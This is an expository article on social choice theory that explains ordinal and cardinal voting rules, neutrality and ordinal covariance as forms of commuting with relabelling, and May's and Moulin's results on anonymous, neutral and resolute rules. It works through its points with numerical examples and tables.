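# Ordinal and cardinal voting rules, and what it means for a rule to commute with relabelling

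## What separates an ordinal voting rule from a cardinal one?

A voting rule is a procedure for turning several people's opinions into one group decision. Social choice theory, the field that studies these procedures, divides them by the information they need. An ordinal rule uses only the order in which each voter ranks the options. A cardinal rule also uses how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one can lead to different results.

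The difference matters most when a majority mildly favours a proposal and a sizeable minority strongly opposes it. Most rules give the majority its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* considers two remedies. One is to raise the share of votes that a proposal needs, which lets a small group (in the extreme case, a single voter) block it. The other is to let voters show on the ballot how strongly they feel, but then somebody has to choose the scale. With too few grades, a strongly opposed minority still loses, and with too many, a vocal minority can easily overrule everyone else.

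### Alternatives, rankings and utilities

The options in a vote are called alternatives, and the one a rule selects is the outcome. A ranking lists the alternatives from best to worst. It must be complete, meaning that it orders every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that a voter who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z.

A utility function assigns each alternative a number, with larger numbers for alternatives the voter likes more. Sorting the numbers gives the voter's ranking. The numbers can't be recovered from the ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, because many assignments of numbers produce the same order. Suppose one voter gives alternatives a, b and c the utilities 10, 8 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank a first, b second and c third, but the first voter finds b almost as good as a,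 while the second finds it hardly better than c. If a voter gives two alternatives the same number, the ranking has to include a tie or follow a tie-breaking convention. *The distortion of distributed voting* (2019), a study of elections split into districts, assumes a fixed tie-breaking rule.

A profile lists every voter's ballot, which is either a ranking or a utility function. A choice rule assigns a result to every possible profile. Many rules return a set of winners, because alternatives can tie. A rule is resolute if it always selects exactly one alternative. A tie-breaking order fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order, makes most familiar rules resolute.

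These terms allow an exact definition. Let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) be a profile of utility functions for n voters, and let f be the rule. Two profiles u and u′ contain the same rankings if, for every voter i and every pair of alternatives x and y,

uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) exactly when u′ᵢ(x) > u′ᵢ(y).

The rule f is ordinal if f(u) = f(u′) for all such pairs of profiles, and cardinal if at least one such pair gives different results. A cardinal rule may therefore agree with some ordinal rule in nearly every election.

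The definition is simpler when there are only two alternatives. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) study a group that must either adopt a reform or keep the status quo. They set everyone's utility from the status quo at zero, so one number represents each voter's preferences, positive for supporters and negative for opponents. A rule is then ordinal if the result depends only on which voters have positive numbers. Their motivating example is a homeowners' association deciding on capital projects such as renovating the pool. Suppose three members value the renovation at 10, 10 and −100. Majority rule approves it, however large the third member's loss. A rule that approves projects whose values sum to more than zero rejects it, but would approve it if the third value were −5.

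### Plurality, Borda and score voting

Three rules will serve as the main examples. Under plurality rule, each voter names one alternative, and the alternative with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the alternatives. With m alternatives, the top one on a ballot earns m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the alternative with the most points wins. Under score voting, also called range voting, each voter gives every alternative a number from a fixed scale, and the alternative with the highest average wins. If every voter scores every alternative, the one with the highest average also has the highest total.

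Plurality and Borda are ordinal because a voter's ranking determines which alternative gets their plurality vote and how many Borda points each alternative gets. Score voting is cardinal. If the scores are the voters' true utilities, an alternative's total score is its social welfare, the sum of everyone's utility, so score voting selects the alternative with the highest social welfare.

Ordinal rules can disagree sharply with one another even though they all work from the same rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

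| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects A, who has 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C. The Borda totals are 24 for A, 44 for B, 38 for C and 20 for D, so Borda elects B. C would beat each rival in a two-way vote, by 13 to 8 against A, 11 to 10 against B and 14 to 7 against D. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, thought such a candidate should win. The two men disagreed about how to use rankings, and their dispute did not involve how strongly voters preferred one candidate to another.

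### One election, counted three ways

Three voters score the alternatives a, b and c on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Score total | 23 | 24 | 3 |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| First places | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Score voting elects b by one point because voter 3 prefers b by 7 points, while voters 1 and 2 prefer a by 2 and 4. Plurality and Borda both elect a. Plurality counts two votes for a and one for b. Borda separates a and b by exactly one point on each ballot, because they are neighbours in all three rankings, so the majority prevails there too.

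Now suppose voter 1 lowers the score of b from 8 to 1 and changes nothing else. Voter 1 still ranks a first, b second and c third, so every ranking in the profile stays the same. The total for b falls from 24 to 17 while a stays at 23, so the score voting winner changes to a. The plurality and Borda counts do not change. Score voting is therefore cardinal by the definition, because the two profiles have the same rankings but different score voting winners.

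A rule may still be cardinal even if its winner stays the same after one change of scores that preserves the rankings. Majority judgement, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed, elects the alternative with the highest median score. In the original election the medians are 10 for a and 8 for b, so a wins. After voter 1's change they are 10 and 6, and a still wins. But if voter 1 instead reports (5, 4, 0), which keeps the same ranking, the median for a drops to 5, the median for b is 6, and b wins. Majority judgement is therefore a cardinal rule too, though it responds to fewer changes than an average does.

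### The ballot and the count

Whether a voting rule is ordinal or cardinal depends on the information it uses, which may be less than the ballots collect. If the ballots ask only for a ranking, the rule must be ordinal because there are no scores to count, but a rule that collects scores can be either. For example, an official could collect the three score sheets above, note the order of the numbers on each, discard the numbers and award Borda points. That rule would be ordinal even though the voters had expressed their intensities in full. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) rightly reserves the word "cardinal" for mechanisms that actually use the numerical scores on the ballots.

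The Borda count adds up numbers just as score voting does, but it is ordinal because each voter's ranking fixes the numbers in advance. If two voters both rank a first and b second, each must give b one point less than a, even if one finds b nearly as good as a and the other finds it nearly worthless. With three alternatives, score voting would be the Borda count if the only permitted score sheets were the six arrangements of 2, 1 and 0. It would be plurality if each voter had to give one alternative 1 and the rest 0, provided that voters gave the 1 to their favourite.

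Approval voting is a useful borderline case because its ballot seems to hold so little information. Each voter approves as many alternatives as he or she likes, and the one with the most approvals wins. This is a score ballot with two grades. It is less detailed than a full ranking in some respects, but it also shows where the voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which a ranking does not. Suppose all three voters approve every alternative they score at 5 or more. In the original election, b has three approvals and a has two, so b wins. After voter 1's change, b loses an approval and the two tie. The rankings are the same in both elections but the results differ, so approval voting is cardinal when voters behave this way.

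A voter's ballot may also differ from their actual preferences, since exaggerating can sometimes get them a better outcome. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get an outcome they truly prefer by submitting a false ballot, whatever ballots the others submit. A rule fails if even one voter can gain by lying at one profile, so score voting fails if voter 1's drop from 8 to 1 was a lie rather than a change of mind.

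### Lotteries and what the numbers mean

Some rules leave part of the decision to chance. Their result is a lottery, which gives each alternative a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Models usually assume that voters value a lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of each alternative's utility multiplied by its probability. The rule in Azrieli and colleagues' model produces a lottery, since it returns the probability of adopting the reform.

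The same definition of an ordinal rule applies when the rule outputs probabilities instead of a winner. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its top alternative is ordinal. In the three-voter election, a wins with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, both before and after voter 1's change. Choosing each alternative with probability proportional to its total score is cardinal, since b's probability falls from 24/50 to 17/43 when voter 1 lowers b's score.

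Lotteries also give strength of preference a concrete meaning for a single person. If voter 1 has utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for a, b and c, a coin toss between a and c is worth 5, so voter 1 would rather have b for certain. A utility of 8 here means that b is exactly as good as a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of a and a 20 per cent chance of c. With utilities of 10, 1 and 0, voter 1 would take the coin toss. Two people with the same ranking can therefore make different choices, and an observer could in principle tell them apart.

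We cannot learn the size of a voter's unit of utility from these choices. If we doubled voter 1's utilities to 20, 16 and 0, their expected utilities would also double, so every comparison between lotteries would come out as before. But the total for a would become 33 and the total for b 32, so the sum of utilities would now favour a, although voter 1's preferences had not changed. To add utilities across people, somebody must decide how much one person's unit is worth in terms of another's.

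### Why economists turned to rankings

Doubts about whether anyone could make that decision on scientific grounds shaped the modern theory of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these doubts to the neoclassical economics of Vilfredo Pareto, Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson. Economists in this tradition adopted a weaker standard, under which a situation is optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. This standard avoids comparing people but leaves many situations unranked.

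In his 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow wanted a method that would rank all the alternatives. He assumed that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and concluded that an ordering describes a person's tastes completely. His orderings are complete and transitive, and they allow indifference between alternatives. His social welfare function takes one ordering from each individual and returns one for society, whereas a choice rule only has to return a winner. Two voters with utilities (10, 8, 0) and (10, 1, 0) for the same three alternatives have the same ordering, so they are identical in this framework and score voting cannot be stated in it. Arrow was blunter in his 1951 book, where he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

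Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no function that turns individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Some later economists blamed this result on how little information rankings contain. Amartya Sen, the most prominent of them, argued that a planner who judges how well off people are under different policies may need information that rankings leave out.

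Arrow's restriction is easier to defend for elections, where the organisers often have no reliable way to learn more than each voter's order of preference. Arrow described all actual election procedures as methods for deriving a winner from voters' ordered lists, even if most do not require the whole list. Score voting does not fit that description. Someone who thinks that utilities can be added may still have reasons to use an ordinal rule. *Truthful approximations to range voting* treats total utility as a sensible measure for judging rules that take no utility numbers as input, and examines how close they can come to the maximum total.

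## What does it mean for a rule to commute with relabelling?

An ordinal rule gives the same result for any two profiles that contain the same rankings. One might describe this symmetry as commuting with order-preserving relabelling, where "relabelling" could mean renaming the alternatives, rescaling the numbers that express voters' utilities, or, if the outcomes lie on a scale, moving them along it. These operations place different demands on a rule, and the description is literally true of only one of them.

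Two definitions help to keep them apart. Let f be a rule, P a profile and g some transformation. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of social rules*, distinguish the following conditions:

- f is invariant under g if f(gP) = f(P).
- f is equivariant under g if f(gP) = g f(P).

A rule commutes with a transformation such as relabelling if transforming the ballots and then counting them gives the same result as counting them and then transforming the winner. This property is called equivariance. The outcome changes in step with the profile, unlike under invariance, where it stays the same when the profile changes.

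Anonymity is an example of invariance. If two voters exchange ballots, the winner should stay the same. Renaming the alternatives requires equivariance, because the names on the ballots are also the names of the possible winners.

### Renaming the alternatives

Let s be a permutation of the alternatives, which gives each one a new name from the same list without using any name twice. To form the profile sP, we replace every name x on every ballot by s(x). A rule is neutral if

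f(sP) = s f(P)

for every profile P and every permutation s. If several alternatives tie, s applies to each of them. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) states the same condition in words: any change of names in the profile should also be applied to the old winners to obtain the new ones.

We can test this on the three-voter election by swapping the names a and b.

| | a before | b before | c before | a after | b after | c after |
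|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Score total | 23 | 24 | 3 | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| First places | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Swapping the names changes the score voting winner from b to a, and the plurality and Borda winner from a to b. In each case the same alternative wins under its new name, as neutrality requires. This holds for any swap in any election, because each alternative keeps its whole column of scores when its name changes, and none of the three counts depends on what a column is called.

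The definition needs a small adjustment for rules that return lotteries, because their outcome is a list of probabilities. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) requires the probability of s(x) in the renamed profile to equal the probability of x in the original. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its top alternative meets this condition in our example, because the renaming makes a and b exchange their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

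Requiring invariance instead, with f(sP) = f(P) for every permutation s, would be a mistake, because the rule would have to return the same winner whether everybody ranked a first or everybody ranked b first. Hadjibeyli and Wilson remark that such a rule must either choose the same thing at every election or always choose everything. This is slightly too strong if there are two or more voters and the list of alternatives is fixed. For example, a rule could elect a whenever two voters submit identical rankings and b whenever they don't, and renaming would never change its result. But an invariant rule can respond only to the pattern of agreement among the voters, not to which alternative they agree on.

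Neutrality is often a reasonable requirement. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) gives the example of a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park. The residents may value these very differently, but the planner has no reason to favour any of the projects in advance. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) says that people who study voting widely regard anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands" of fairness. Yet many organisations depart from neutrality to make the existing arrangement harder to replace, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority to amend a constitution.

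### Rescaling the voters' utilities

Now leave the names alone and change the numbers. For each voter i, choose a strictly increasing function φᵢ, which may differ from voter to voter, and replace the utility uᵢ(x) by φᵢ(uᵢ(x)). An increasing function never changes which of two numbers is larger, so every ranking stays the same. A rule is ordinal if

f(φ₁∘u₁, …, φₙ∘uₙ) = f(u₁, …, uₙ)

for every profile and every choice of these functions. (The symbol ∘ means "applied to the result of".) This agrees with the earlier definition in terms of rankings. If two utility functions give the same ranking, we can always find an increasing function that turns one into the other, by matching their values in order and joining the points with straight lines.

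The condition is an invariance because the functions φᵢ act on utility numbers, while the outcome is an alternative such as a. So φ₁(a) is undefined, and even if it were defined, we would have to decide which voter's function to apply to the outcome.

We can test the three rules by applying φ(t) = t²/10 to every score in the original election. This function is increasing on the scale from 0 to 10 and leaves both endpoints unchanged.

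| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Voter 3 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Score total | 20.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| First places | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Plurality and Borda still elect a. Score voting elected b before and now elects a, so it fails the test even though every voter used the same function. It passes if we allow only functions that multiply all voters' scores by the same positive number and then add a constant, which can differ between voters. For example, adding 5 to all of voter 1's scores raises every total by 5, and doubling everybody's scores doubles every total, so b stays ahead in both cases.

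Majority judgement, which compares median scores, keeps the same winner under more relabellings. The medians for a and b were 10 and 8, and become 10 and 6.4. Any increasing function preserves their order if all voters use it, because the middle score stays in the middle. The winner can change only when voters use different functions, as in the earlier example where voter 1 alone lowered two scores.

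A cardinal rule remains cardinal even when the ends of every voter's scale are fixed. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim 2013) gives each voter's favourite the value 1 and least preferred alternative the value 0, so only the values in between express intensity. On this scale voter 1 values b at 0.8, voter 2 values b at 0.5 and voter 3 values a at 2/9. The totals are about 2.22 for a and 2.3 for b, so adding the values still elects b. If voter 1's value for b falls to 0.1, the total for b drops to 1.6 and a wins, even though no voter's ranking has changed.

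Kim defines neutral and ordinal rules separately. A rule is neutral if rearranging the alternatives in the profile rearranges the outcome in the same way. A rule is ordinal if a change of values that preserves the rankings does not affect the outcome.

### Neutral rules that are not ordinal, and the reverse

A rule can have either property without the other, as these four examples show.

| | Neutral | Not neutral |
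|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Borda, with ties kept | Keep the status quo unless at least three-quarters of voters rank the same rival first |
| Cardinal | Score voting | Score voting with a bonus for the incumbent |

The Borda count commutes with relabelling only if it keeps its ties. If ties were broken alphabetically, a would win a tie with b both before and after their names were swapped, although the swap should make b the winner. Some profiles are so symmetrical that any rule treating all voters and all alternatives alike must produce a tie.

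If b is the status quo in the top-right rule, b wins the original election because only two of the three voters rank a first, which is less than the required three-quarters. After the swap, b has two first places and a has one, so b wins again. Neutrality would require the winner to change from b to a. The rule is still ordinal, since it depends only on voters' first choices.

The bottom-right rule adds 2 points to the incumbent's total. If a is the incumbent, a wins the original election by 25 to 24 and the renamed one by 26 to 23, so the rule is not neutral. The rule is cardinal because voter 2 could raise b's score from 6 to 9 without changing any ranking, and b would then win by 27 to 25.

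This kind of bonus also appears in the theory of decisions with payments. Mishra and Sen discuss a theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts about groups that can charge or compensate their members. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, members may have any utilities, and each alternative wins in at least one profile. If some scheme of payments makes honesty the best policy for every member, whatever the others report, then the rule must choose an alternative x that maximises

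λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x) − κ(x).

The weights λᵢ are zero or positive, with at least one positive, and κ(x) is a fixed number for each alternative. A negative κ(x) is a bonus for x and a positive one is a handicap. If the rule must also be neutral, these constants drop out, leaving the weighted sum of utilities.

The weights may still differ between voters, because neutrality concerns only the alternatives. The rule that counts voter 1's scores double is neutral but not anonymous. It elects a, as doubling that voter's utilities did earlier, and it elects b after the swap.

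### Groups and orbits

Doing one renaming after another is itself a renaming, some renaming undoes each one, and leaving all the names alone counts as a renaming too. Mathematicians call a collection of operations with these properties a group. The group acts on the profiles when each operation turns every profile into a profile, and performing two operations in succession has the same effect as performing their combination.

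The orbit of a profile is the set of all profiles we can reach from it using the operations in the group. Since every operation can be undone, each profile belongs to exactly one orbit. If three voters rank three alternatives without ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Each orbit contains six profiles, one for each way of relabelling the alternatives, so there are 36 orbits.

A neutral rule is determined by its outcome at one profile from each orbit. If it elects a when the rankings are abc, abc and bac, equivariance determines the winners at the other five profiles in that orbit. *Symmetric majority rules* (2015) uses this idea to study rules with several symmetries, choosing one representative profile from each orbit. If voters may also exchange ballots, the orbits become larger, and the 216 profiles form only 10 of them.

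The increasing functions that rescale utilities also form a group, and the orbit of a utility profile under this group contains every profile with the same rankings. An ordinal rule gives the same result for every profile in that orbit. A neutral rule usually gives different results for different profiles in an orbit under renaming, but the renaming that turns one profile into another also turns the first result into the second.

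We can also start from a rule and ask which operations it commutes with. *Equitable voting rules* (2018) considers the permutations of voters that never affect a given rule's outcome. If the rule is anonymous, every permutation qualifies. The paper proposes a weaker standard than anonymity, calling a rule equitable if, for any two voters, at least one of these permutations puts the first in the second's place.

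Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, each district takes a majority vote, and the side with more districts wins. If the districts vote yes-yes-no, yes-yes-no and no-no-no, then yes wins with four votes out of nine. But if a yes voter in the first district swaps places with a no voter in the third, yes keeps only one district and loses, so the rule is not anonymous. It is still equitable, because we can move any voter into any other voter's place by exchanging whole districts and rearranging people within them, and neither operation affects the result.

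In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) train a neural network that is equivariant under reorderings of the voters and candidates, so the voting rules it learns are anonymous and neutral by construction. Earlier networks were invariant under reorderings of the voters, which guaranteed anonymity but not neutrality.

### Moving outcomes along a scale

So far the alternatives have been names in no particular order. Sometimes they are numbers, such as a tax rate or the temperature of an office. Suppose each voter i reports a preferred number xᵢ, and the rule turns these reports into a single number on the same scale. Let g be a strictly increasing, continuous function that maps the scale onto itself. The rule commutes with g if

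f(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)) = g(f(x₁, …, xₙ)).

Ordinal covariance is the requirement that this hold for every such g.

Three neighbours are voting on the size of a square park, and their preferred side lengths are 10, 20 and 60 metres. The median is 20 metres and the mean is 30 metres, which would give areas of 400 and 900 square metres. If they vote on area instead, so that g(t) = t², their votes become 100, 400 and 3,600 square metres. The median is 400, which gives the same park as before. The mean is about 1,367, which gives sides of about 37 metres, so a group that uses the mean gets a bigger park only because its members voted on area rather than side length.

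The mean does commute with some changes of scale. If the neighbours had reported lengths in feet, the mean would have given the same park. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) shows that all the functions g that commute with a given numerical summary, such as a mean or a maximum, form a group. For the mean, the group consists of the functions g(t) = at + b with a > 0, which change only the unit and the zero point. For the maximum, it contains every strictly increasing, continuous function from the real line onto itself.

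The names for this property can be confusing. Bellini and Liebrich call it ordinal covariance. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, call functions that have it "order invariant", although the condition is an equivariance in the sense used here. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, use "ordinality" for a closely related property that also allows increasing functions with flat stretches. Kim's ordinal rules satisfy a different condition, in which relabelling does not change the outcome.

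Ordinal covariance has the same form as neutrality, requiring the outcome to be relabelled in the same way as the points on the scale, but the relabelling g must preserve the order of the points. The median commutes with these order-preserving relabellings but not with all relabellings. For example, if we swap the labels 10 and 20 in the park example and leave all other numbers alone, the reports become 20, 10 and 60. Their median is still 20, but neutrality would require 10.

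Ordinal rules literally commute with order-preserving relabelling only in this setting, provided that "ordinal" describes rules that select one of the reports by its position in the order, as the median does. There is no order to preserve when we rename candidates, and an ordinal rule may fail to be neutral. Rescaling utilities does preserve an order, but the winner stays the same.

### Why the length of the scale matters

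Every rule satisfies ordinal covariance on a finite list of grades if g must be a one-to-one map of the list to itself. With the five grades bad, weak, fair, good and excellent, g has to send the lowest grade to the lowest, the next to the next, and so on, because it preserves order. So g leaves every grade unchanged, and every rule commutes with such a map.

The condition regains some force if we think of g as changing the numbers that stand for the grades. Suppose three judges award bad, bad and excellent. If the five grades are coded 1 to 5, the mean is 7/3, which rounds to 2, or weak. If excellent is coded as 10 instead, the mean is 4, or good. The median is bad under both codes. Marichal and Mesiar prove that a function on the number line is ordinally covariant exactly when it gives a definite rule for every finite list of grades, whatever increasing code we use.

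There are infinitely many order-preserving maps on the whole real line, and requiring a rule to commute with all of them restricts it severely. Suppose two voters report 10 and 20, and the rule returns 15. Some increasing function g leaves 10 and 20 fixed but moves 15 to 16. Applying g doesn't change the reports, so the rule must still return 15, but commuting with g would require it to return 16. The same argument excludes every number other than 10 and 20.

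Suppose the rule returns 10, the first voter's report. For any two numbers x₁ < x₂, some increasing function takes 10 to x₁ and 20 to x₂, so the rule must return the first voter's report whenever it is the lower one. We can choose separately which report the rule returns when the first voter's is higher, but there is no choice to make when the two are equal. That leaves four rules for two voters: the first voter's report, the second voter's report, the lower report and the higher report. With five grades and two voters, by contrast, there are 5²⁵ rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, and all of them commute with the only order-preserving map of the list.

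## When can a rule treat voters and alternatives alike and never tie?

A rule can easily be both anonymous and neutral if it may return ties. Whether an anonymous and neutral rule can also be resolute depends on how many voters and alternatives there are.

### May's theorem

Suppose there are two alternatives, a and b. Each voter votes for a, votes for b or abstains, and the result is a, b or a tie. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. The last condition means that if a ties or wins and one voter then changes their vote in a's favour, a must win outright, and likewise for b.

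In the proof, anonymity means that only the numbers of votes for a and b matter. If the numbers are equal, swapping the names a and b changes neither number, so neutrality requires a tie. Now suppose a has k more votes than b. If k of a's supporters abstained, the result would be a tie. If they then vote one at a time, a wins after the first vote and keeps winning after each later one.

May's ballots don't record how strongly voters prefer one alternative to the other. Score voting with two alternatives is also anonymous, neutral and positively responsive, since raising one alternative's score in a tie makes that alternative win. So the three conditions single out majority rule only if the ballots are ordinal.

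Majority rule never ties if the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains. If the number is even, every rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must sometimes tie, including majority rule.

### Why symmetrical ballots rule out a winner

Xia gives a proof for two voters. Voter 1 ranks a above b, and voter 2 ranks b above a. Suppose a resolute rule elects a. If we swap the names a and b, voter 1 ranks b first and voter 2 ranks a first, and neutrality requires the winner to change to b. But the new profile contains the same two ballots with the voters exchanged, so anonymity requires the winner to remain a. The same contradiction arises if the rule elects b.

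A rule can have any two of the three properties. A dictatorship is neutral and resolute. The rule that elects a unless both voters prefer b is anonymous and resolute, and majority rule with ties allowed is anonymous and neutral.

The argument works for any number of voters and alternatives. Let s be a renaming that leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, although individual ballots may change hands. Anonymity gives f(sP) = f(P), and neutrality gives f(sP) = s f(P), so

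s f(P) = f(P).

The winner must therefore be a fixed point of s, meaning an alternative whose name s leaves unchanged. If s changes every name, the rule cannot choose a winner.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) illustrates this with three voters whose rankings are abc, bca and cab. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns abc into bca, bca into cab, and cab into abc, which leaves the same collection of ballots. An anonymous rule must therefore choose the same winner as before, while a neutral rule must rename the winner along with the other alternatives. Since every alternative gets a new name, no rule that is both anonymous and neutral can choose a single winner.

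The same obstacle applies when voters give scores. If one of two voters gives a 10 and b 0, and the other gives a 0 and b 10, swapping the names of a and b still exchanges the two ballots. Exact ties may be rarer when voters have many scores to choose from, but a resolute rule must choose a single winner in every profile. If voters may give all the alternatives the same score, the problem arises for any number of voters, because renaming the alternatives doesn't change a profile in which everyone does so.

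### Moulin's two conditions

In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which numbers of voters and alternatives allow an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule, assuming that every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties. His answer depends on whether the rule must also be Pareto efficient. An efficient rule never elects an alternative if every voter prefers some other alternative to it. Bubboloni and Nardi (2023), in *Symmetry groups for social preference functions*, state the two results separately. With n voters and m alternatives:

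- Without efficiency, a rule exists exactly when m is not a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1. The sum may have a single term and may repeat a divisor.
- With efficiency, a rule exists exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1. Here m! is the product of the numbers from 1 to m, and gcd is the greatest common divisor, so the condition means that no number from 2 to m divides n.

Papers sometimes quote the gcd condition without mentioning efficiency, which makes the impossibility seem to cover more cases than it does. With five voters and six alternatives, for example, an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists because 6 is not a multiple of 5. But no such rule can be efficient, because 5 divides 6!.

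The divisors come from the renamings of alternatives that leave a profile's ballots unchanged as a collection. Let k be the number of these renamings, counting the one that changes nothing. Every renaming except that one changes every ranking, so the k renamings turn each ballot into k different ballots, all equally common in the profile. Hence k divides n. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* puts two alternatives in the same class if one of these renamings turns the first into the second.

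This 2020 proof then uses the fact that the size of each class divides k, and therefore n. If an alternative is alone in its class, all k renamings leave it fixed, so the rule can elect it. If there is no such alternative, every class has at least two members, and the class sizes are divisors of n that add up to m.

If m is not such a sum, every profile has at least one possible winner. We can then build a rule by choosing a possible winner for one profile in each orbit.

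If m is such a sum, we can construct a profile that has no possible winner. Take six voters and five alternatives, where 5 = 2 + 3. Let the renaming swap a and b and turn c into d, d into e and e into c. If we apply the renaming repeatedly to abcde, we get badec, abecd, bacde, abdec and baecd before returning to abcde. If each voter submits a different one of these six ballots, the renaming leaves the collection of ballots unchanged but moves every alternative.

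The efficient case uses a similar profile. Suppose a prime number p no larger than m divides n. Split the voters into p equal groups that all rank the same p alternatives at the top, in the same cyclic order but with a different starting point for each group. All voters rank the remaining alternatives below these in the same fixed order. Rotating the names of the top p alternatives leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so none of them can be the winner. Any other alternative is inefficient, because every voter ranks all of the top p above it. If no such prime exists, k must be 1, because k divides both n and m!, the number of all renamings. The profile then has no symmetry that restricts the choice, so the rule can choose any efficient alternative.

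The results for small elections are as follows.

| Alternatives | 2 voters | 3 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters | 6 voters | 7 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | efficient | none | efficient | none | efficient |
| 3 | inefficient only | none | inefficient only | efficient | none | efficient |
| 4 | none | inefficient only | none | efficient | none | efficient |
| 5 | inefficient only | inefficient only | inefficient only | none | none | efficient |
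| 6 | none | none | none | inefficient only | none | efficient |

Rules that treat voters and candidates alike and never tie exist in fewer cases when ballots are shorter. Suppose seven voters choose among five candidates and each names only one. If a, b and c get one vote each and d and e get two each, we can rotate the names a, b and c and swap d and e without changing the collection of votes. This relabelling moves every candidate, so no rule can pick a single winner and still treat the candidates alike. Such a rule does exist if the seven voters rank all five candidates. Xia extends Moulin's analysis to shorter ballots and shows that the impossibility applies to New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, in which voters could rank up to five candidates.

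### Two voters and three alternatives

Such a rule exists for two voters and three alternatives because 3 is not a multiple of 2, but it has to make some strange choices. By neutrality, we can assume that one voter ranks the alternatives abc.

| Other voter's ranking | Renaming that exchanges the ballots | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| abc | none needed, as the ballots are identical | a, b or c |
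| acb | swap b and c | a |
| bac | swap a and b | c |
| cba | swap a and c | b |
| bca | none | a, b or c |

The missing ranking, cab, leads to the same orbit as bca. Any of the three alternatives can be the winner in two of the five rows, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 anonymous, neutral and resolute rules.

Some of the forced choices are sensible. When the ballots are abc and acb, both voters rank a first, and when they are abc and cba, b is a natural compromise. But when they are abc and bac, all nine rules must elect c, which both voters rank last. The ballots give no reason to choose between a and b, and the rules are resolute, so they cannot declare a tie and must reject both.

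Bubboloni and Gori (2019), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, cite a 2015 result by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly that when there are more alternatives than voters, any anonymous, neutral and resolute rule also behaves in ways that are even less desirable than inefficiency.

A group may want a complete ranking of the alternatives instead of a single winner. Bubboloni and Gori proved in earlier work that an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule of this type exists exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1, even if the rule need not be efficient. The condition is stricter because a renaming that moves any alternative changes every ranking. For example, swapping a and b turns the ballots abc and bac into each other, so the outcome must stay the same. A rule can elect c, but the swap would change any collective ranking it returned.

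### Breaking ties

Most organisations use a rule that can tie and add a way to break ties. One common method uses a fixed order of the alternatives, which violates neutrality, as we saw with alphabetical order. Another lets a particular voter decide, which violates anonymity, as Bubboloni and Gori (2018) point out in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that legislatures often give up neutrality by keeping the status quo when votes are equal.

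Such a violation may be acceptable if the voters or alternatives already differ in some relevant way. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees of sizes h₁, …, hᵣ and the alternatives into classes of sizes m₁, …, mₜ. They require equal treatment only within each subcommittee and each class. A resolute rule that returns rankings then exists exactly when

gcd(h₁, …, hᵣ, m₁! × … × mₜ!) = 1.

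A committee with a chair always meets this condition, because the chair is a subcommittee of size 1. Dividing the alternatives into groups can also make the condition hold. Three voters cannot rank four job candidates under full anonymity and neutrality, since 3 divides 4!. If the rule may treat two female candidates differently from two male ones, the condition becomes gcd(3, 2! × 2!) = gcd(3, 4) = 1, so a rule exists.

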